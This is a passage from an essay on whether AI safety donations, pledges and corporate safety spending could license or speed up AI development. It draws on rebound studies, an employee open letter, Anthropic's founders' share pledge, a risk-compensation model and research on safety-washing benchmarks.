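The best evidence for a rebound comes from cases where people could believe that an offset had cancelled the harm. If the pledge had the same proportional effect as ClimateSmart, a researcher who would otherwise stay five years would stay three to eight weeks longer, and the gift would be worthwhile in every row of the table. With the rebound estimated for guests at the Nuremberg hostel, the researcher would stay three to nine months longer. The 23% rebound implied by the study of companies that stopped buying carbon credits would add 14 months, enough for the gift to backfire in the last two rows.

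These calculations only show which sizes of rebound would matter. A household can use 2% more electricity, but an employee either leaves or stays, so donating might keep a few people in their jobs for years and not change most donors' plans. Pay, colleagues and interest in the work also affect whether someone stays, and guilt may play a small part. ClimateSmart members could trust an independent certifier, while the people who discussed the pledge could not agree whether full compensation took 10% of pay or 200%. A donor who understands how uncertain the gift's effect is should feel less relief.

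In the hostel, a live display that let guests watch the kilowatt-hours rise seemed to prevent the rebound. AI researchers have no equivalent, because they cannot see how many days a piece of code has brought forward the arrival of dangerous AI.

The laboratory experiments on licensing suggest that merely feeling generous is unlikely to keep many people in harmful jobs, at least if they give privately. A public pledge may be more likely to keep them there because other people see it, though the evidence for that is thin. The workplace experiments do not help much because their results conflict.

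Moral credentials are harder to dismiss, because a record of safety donations could make it easier for a donor to see the next doubtful project as acceptable. Ngo describes something similar among researchers who cared about safety. He argues that they could always imagine a future in which their preferred project helped, and that incentives inside AI companies encouraged them to focus on those futures. This is one participant's interpretation, with no comparison group. The researchers may simply have believed their arguments, and Ngo does not claim to be confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

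### Staff who ask for a way to slow down

Strong commitment to a goal can also lead to moral consistency. In Mathex and colleagues' experiment, people with strong environmental attitudes acted consistently after a good deed. Many people at AI companies care deeply about safety, so a donation could strengthen that commitment and make them more willing to refuse a project or resign.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter from July, may be an example of such commitment. In it, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They feared that AI systems would soon do AI research themselves and that progress would become too fast to control. Gao signed it, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter had 1,134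 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list from 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

The signatories were asking for something that could restrict their own work. If working on safety or donating to it simply made people comfortable with what their company does, we would not expect so many to sign. Some employees signed anonymously, which suggests they thought speaking out could harm them.

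But signing probably required little of most of them. The letter calls only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this wording allowed people to sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or whether to slow down yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction.

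OpenAI and Anthropic both made supportive statements to CNN, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), so the signatories were not defying their employers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

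We also cannot tell from the letter whether an earlier good deed caused anyone to sign, because we do not know what the same people would have done without one. Signing may itself be a good deed that licenses further capability work. The letter's explanation that competition stops any single company from slowing down provides a justification. An employee could sign, conclude that only governments can solve the problem and return to work feeling less guilty. On the other hand, a signature is a small request, and agreeing to it could make employees more willing to agree to a larger one.

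*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a larger commitment, in which researchers promise to stop capability work for a set number of months if enough employees at every leading laboratory promise the same. They could take leave or work only on safety during that time. This would reduce the harmful activity directly, so there would be no offset to cause a rebound. The promise would also be a better sign of consistency than the letter, but only if enough people signed for it to take effect, because until then they would give up almost nothing.

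## Investors and laboratories: safety spending, acceleration and safety-washing

Investors and AI companies can pair acceleration with good works on a much larger scale than a subscriber or an employee can. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to charity 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. AI companies also pay for safety research while they build more powerful systems. Moral licensing is only one way such spending could speed up AI. The spending could also win over investors, customers and regulators, or reduce the danger enough that going faster looks reasonable. The actions of investors and companies so far are consistent with all of these explanations.

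### How safety spending could speed up AI

Suppose an AI company spends $1 billion on safety research and then releases a model six months earlier than it otherwise would have. Its managers may feel that they have done their part and worry less about a doubtful release, which would be moral licensing. Or the research may have reassured a regulator who would have objected, or attracted investors whose money paid for more computing power. This would be safety-washing if the company presented the research as improving safety when it did little or nothing to improve it. If the research worked and the managers think the model is now less dangerous, they may decide that an earlier release is worth the remaining risk, which is called risk compensation.

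Safety-washing requires no self-deception, because a manager who privately thinks the research is worthless can still advertise it. That manager has no reason to feel less guilty afterwards. Real safety work can also persuade people. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) describes an interview in which Amodei said Anthropic's commercial success follows from its goal of building safe AI, because businesses want models they can control and understand. If he is right, good safety work brings in customers whose money pays for further development, and nobody has misled them.

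Risk compensation can occur without guilt. It resembles the economic model of ClimateSmart, in which households used more electricity because they believed each kilowatt-hour now did less damage. But an AI catastrophe would also harm the managers, so even selfish managers have a reason to slow down when the risk is high and speed up when it is low.

| Explanation | Whose view changes | Can it happen if the safety work is real? | What should weaken it |
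|---|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | The people doing the harmful work | Yes | Not feeling that one has done good |
| Safety-washing | Investors, customers, regulators or the public | No, or only if the company exaggerates | Outsiders learning how little the work does |
| Risk compensation | Whoever sets the pace | Yes | A limit on capabilities |

### When safer systems lead to more dangerous use

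*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the idea to a 1975 paper by Peltzman, who found that drivers largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The essay suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have had a similar effect. The technique makes models more reliable, so some companies may have felt comfortable releasing more capable models than they would have without it.

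The essay gives a simple model with one AI company. Other people do an amount of safety work, S, and the company then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls as the system becomes more capable and rises with safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the company gets C + k, where k is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. It therefore chooses C to maximise

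e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

Setting the derivative to zero gives C = S − k, or no deployment at all if S is less than k. At that choice, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

e^(−(1 − k/S)).

If k is zero, the chance is about 37% however much safety work people do. If k is positive, which is more likely according to the essay, it falls as safety work increases. The next table shows this for k = 1, first with no limit on capabilities and then with a limit of 3.

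| Safety work (S) | Capabilities, no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Capabilities, limit of 3 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

Doubling safety work from 2 to 4 halves the danger of each unit of capability, much like an offset with a quality of 0.5. The company also triples its capabilities, a rebound of 200%, which exceeds the 100% at which such an offset breaks even.

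The last two columns resemble the history of flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once they were safe enough for people to fly regularly, further improvements reduced the risk of each flight. Airlines had little to gain by becoming more reckless, since passengers would save only a few minutes and a little money.

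Risk compensation is therefore strongest when safety concerns are making people hold back a lot. One reader of the essay doubted that AI companies were holding back much and thought they might never do so. In that case, safety work simply makes AI safer. The author agreed that there was little restraint at the time but expected more as systems became more dangerous. The author took no position on how large risk compensation is for AI, but noted that researchers who measure efforts to make systems safer usually find that they help at least somewhat.

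Competition can make the problem worse. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* and Trager, Bova and colleagues' *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022) present the same interactive model of companies that trade safety against performance. Suppose researchers discover a cheap way to make AI systems safer, and every company learns of it. Each can now build a more powerful system at the same risk, and may have to in order to keep up with its rivals. This can cancel the whole benefit of the discovery, unless the companies were already building the most powerful systems they could.

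Modeling Cooperation nevertheless considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would increase total risk in practice. In its model, that happens only if the improvement helps at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. The essay's one-company model makes a similar assumption about safety work, so the table shows that backfire is possible but not how likely it is.

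*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes another model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two companies share the risk of a disaster. They can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Safety work that moved them from high to low risk might therefore remove their reason to hold back. But people in a race may respond more to their rivals than to the danger. In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and the researchers varied the maximum risk to each participant. Falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development. If AI companies behave the same way, making AI safer might not speed them up much, because pressure from competitors already determines their pace.

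### Two meanings of safety-washing

The word "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", which a critic coined for hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment but mainly wanted to save on laundry. Safety-washing can be a form of public relations, as when an AI company features its safety team in publicity but gives it no power, or defines safety as whatever its customers already want.

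In the second meaning of safety-washing, researchers misrepresent general progress in AI as progress in safety. This meaning comes from *Safetywashing*, in which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing how safe models are, measure anything besides general ability. They combined the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, using the combination that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the tests. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

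Two popular measures of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want, correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 79% for MT-Bench, in which AI models grade a chatbot's answers to 80 questions, and 62% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low. Both alignment measures also correlated strongly with the computing power used in training, so a company could improve its alignment scores by training a larger model.

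With only 26 models, these correlations are imprecise. If every model had a score on both measures, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 57 to 90% for MT-Bench and 31 to 81% for Chatbot Arena. The Chatbot Arena correlation might therefore be below the researchers' threshold. Several of the models also came from the same companies, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

Even when scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with capability, the better-scoring models may be safer, because a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But if that improvement comes automatically with a larger model, it cannot offset the harm of building one, just as a dinner that was already planned cannot make up for missing a friend's game. A low correlation does not guarantee that a benchmark is good, since it could measure something unrelated to both capability and safety.

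The public relations meaning concerns what a company tells outsiders, while the benchmark meaning also covers researchers who have misled themselves. Such self-deception matters for risk compensation because, in the essay's model, a company that overestimates how much each additional piece of safety work helps will increase capabilities more than it should. If its favourite safety benchmark mostly measures capability, scores will improve with every larger model, and managers could mistake gains in capability for gains in safety.

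### Whether safety-washing requires intent

In an online discussion about Anthropic's research fellowship, one participant argued that safety-washing has to be deliberate, and that "accidental safety-washing" makes as little sense as accidental first-degree murder. The participant judged that at least four of six papers from the programme were aimed at safety, and that the papers' supervisors sincerely cared about it. Another defender thought that if the research was useless, the researchers had simply made a mistake, and that calling it "safety-washing" attacked their motives.

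A critic replied that most greenwashing involves no conscious plan either, and that statisticians at tobacco companies probably convinced themselves they were honest. In the critic's view, safety research becomes safety-washing when its mistakes tend to favour the company funding it, whatever the researchers think they are doing. The defender answered that many of these researchers had worried about AI for years before joining a company, and that some would surely have resigned and spoken out if the work were a sham. The critic said non-disclosure agreements kept people quiet, although Anthropic had said it did not plan to enforce them.

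Safety-washing, as defined here, depends on what the work achieves and how the company presents it, not on intent. Applying this definition requires knowing what makes AI safer, which is harder to establish than whether a factory emits carbon dioxide. For example, some researchers who work on biased or hateful output think it is the most important safety problem. Others regard it as a distraction from the risk of human extinction, and could accuse the first group of safety-washing simply because they disagree.

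Researchers who make honest mistakes should sometimes err in ways that cost their employer money, such as concluding that a harmless model is too dangerous to release. If nearly all of the researchers' mistakes made it easier to release models, incentives would be a better explanation than honest error, but nobody in the discussion had counted how many mistakes went each way.

Intent also affects whether safety-washing and licensing can occur together. People who know that their safety work is worthless have little reason to feel virtuous about it, while those who believe in it might feel licensed. Both can still occur in the same company. For example, an executive might fund a safety team purely for publicity, and engineers who take the team seriously might then feel better about building more powerful models.

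### How a good record could excuse a company

A good record does not always help, as in the study of the executive who passed over Black employees. Effron and Monin (2010) found in *Letting people off the hook* that observers were more lenient towards a man's blatant sexual harassment if he had fought drug use among teenagers, but not if he had fought sexual harassment. When it was unclear whether he had done anything wrong, either good deed made them more lenient.

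If people judge companies in the same way, safety research should help an AI company's reputation most when its conduct is debatable, as when it releases a model after inconclusive tests. Outsiders may assume that a company that does safety research had good reasons for the release. The research should help much less if the company hides a test result showing that the model is dangerous. A large gift to fight malaria might help in both cases. Researchers could test this fairly easily by describing a fictional company to people and varying its good deeds and its conduct.

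Such leniency could also make licensing more likely. Merritt and colleagues argue that good deeds license people by making them feel secure about their morality, and praise from outsiders could add to that security. Managers might then make more doubtful decisions, continue to receive praise for their safety work and feel even more secure. Rotella and colleagues also found in their meta-analysis that licensing was strongest among people who knew that others were observing them, as the heads of AI companies do.

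However, the evidence for that is thin, and nobody has shown that managers respond to praise this way. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy* tests the theory that observers see hypocrisy when somebody uses good deeds to feel less guilty than they should about a public wrong, even if that person has deceived no one. A company that openly described its safety spending as making up for acceleration might therefore lose sympathy.

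### Gifts that grow with a company's valuation

Amodei announced the co-founders' pledge in an essay in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), his reason was the danger that extreme concentrations of wealth will "break society". Forbes then estimated each co-founder's wealth at $3.7 billion, so the pledge was worth about $21 billion. At the IPO price ten months later, it was worth more than five times as much. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* values the pledge at about $150 billion, probably because it used a later share price.

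Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the shares each co-founder held in September, which add up to about 1.7 billion. Every $1 increase in the share price therefore adds about $1.4 billion to the pledge. The IPO filing confirms the pledge, but World Journal reports that the filing also describes it as voluntary and revocable, and that the co-founders have not decided when to give or to whom. By one estimate, only 36% of the original Giving Pledge signatories who have died kept their promise to give away half of their wealth.

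The pledge's stated purpose is to reduce inequality, not to offset acceleration, and we do not know how much of the money will go to AI safety. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* notes that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that supports both AI safety and global health. A founder could still feel that the gift makes up for some harm, and the experiments in which people only promised to give blood suggest that a pledge might license harmful behavior before anyone pays it.

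It is tempting to think that a gift of shares gives founders more reason to make the company grow. Suppose a founder values each dollar that goes to charity at w dollars of their own money. When their shares rise by $1, they keep 20 cents and charity gets 80, so the rise is worth

0.2 + 0.8w.

A founder who values a dollar given to charity half as much as a dollar kept (w = 0.5) gains 60 cents from each dollar of growth, compared with a full dollar without the pledge. A founder with w above 1 wants growth more than a selfish person would, but would have given the money away even without a pledge. In this model, the pledge therefore never increases the founder's incentive to grow. If it leads them to speed up AI, it must do so for another reason, such as an easier conscience or the goodwill it earns them.

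The pledge also does not reduce the co-founders' power to set the company's pace. They control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special share. World Journal reports that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how to cast those votes.

#### Investors who give away their gains

According to KSL, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. They also founded Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety among other causes. Giving up the stake removes their personal financial motive, but if the nonprofit spends the money on causes they care about, they still have a reason to want Anthropic to do well.

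Gifts of this kind can look more than large enough to cover the harm. On the Claude subscriber's assumptions, cancelling the harm from $100 of AI spending would cost between 50 cents and $15. A $100 investment in Anthropic in September 2025, when the company was worth $183 billion, would have been worth $820 when it went public at $1.5 trillion, or less if it had issued new shares in the meantime. Even $15 is only a few per cent of such a stake.

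But the money pays for AI development at once, while safety organisations receive theirs only after the investor gives the shares away. That may be too late if the most dangerous systems arrive soon. The investment could also do much more than $100 worth of harm if it encourages others to invest. (Somebody who buys shares on the stock market usually pays another shareholder and not the company, so the direct effect of such a purchase is much smaller.)

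#### Backing the safer company

Some investors may regard investing as the good deed. When Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, a partner at the lead investor, ICONIQ, said the investment reflected "our belief in their values", according to Anthropic (2025). Anthropic said the money would help it meet demand from businesses, expand abroad and deepen its safety research, so an investor who approves of the safety research also funds acceleration.

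*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses a model of competing developers to show that supporting the safer one can be harmful. When one developer is only somewhat more worried about disaster than its rival, giving it more money may lead the rival to cut back on safety to keep up. The more cautious developer is less willing to do this if its rival gets the money instead. Supporting the cautious developer often works better when it is much more cautious than the others, and the problem does not arise with a developer that cares only about safety. An investor would need to know which case applies, and a company that wants the investment has a strong incentive to appear much more cautious than its rivals.

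### What the laboratories did

In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to safety research. If OpenAI then sped up its other work, the timing could help explain why. A promise can license people or impress outsiders as soon as a company makes it, whereas risk compensation should begin only once the research succeeds or seems to. But OpenAI already had strong commercial reasons to speed up, and we do not know how fast it would have gone without the promise.

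The promise also covered a fixed amount of computing power. If a company's total computing power grows tenfold, what was once 20% becomes 2%. Even if the research fully offset the harm at first, it would offset a smaller share of it as the company grew, unlike the co-founders' pledge, which grows with the company's value.

In February 2026, a month after Amodei announced the gift of the founders' shares, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The timing is weak evidence of moral licensing, since the company could easily have started rewriting its safety policy before the gift was announced. Competition also explains the change without licensing, because a company with no record of good works could have responded to the same pressure in the same way. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's IPO filing, reads the filing as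 saying that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and will lose to rivals if it does not get AI to help improve AI.

The filing is also weak evidence of safety-washing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes it as describing a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", which the filing presents as an advantage. The filing also warns investors that the company may make decisions that hurt its financial performance. thezvi thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. A company trying to impress people with its sacrifices would emphasize both, but investors may prefer to hear that safety costs little.

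Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 over safety concerns. This is evidence against the idea that their earlier safety work left them free to ignore danger. It also suggests that perceived risk now restrains these companies at least sometimes, which is when risk compensation becomes important. If better safeguards let a company resume training sooner, they have sped the company up, even if everyone involved behaves responsibly.

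The pauses do not rule out licensing. A company might have paused sooner or for longer if its managers had felt less sure of their own good intentions, and a pause could itself count as a good deed and license faster work afterwards. Testing this would require comparing the company with a similar one that had not done the same safety work. The study of carbon credits could compare companies that stopped buying them with companies that continued. A similar comparison is hard to make for AI because only a few companies build the most advanced systems, they react to one another, and no outside event has forced some of them to give up safety spending while the others kept it.
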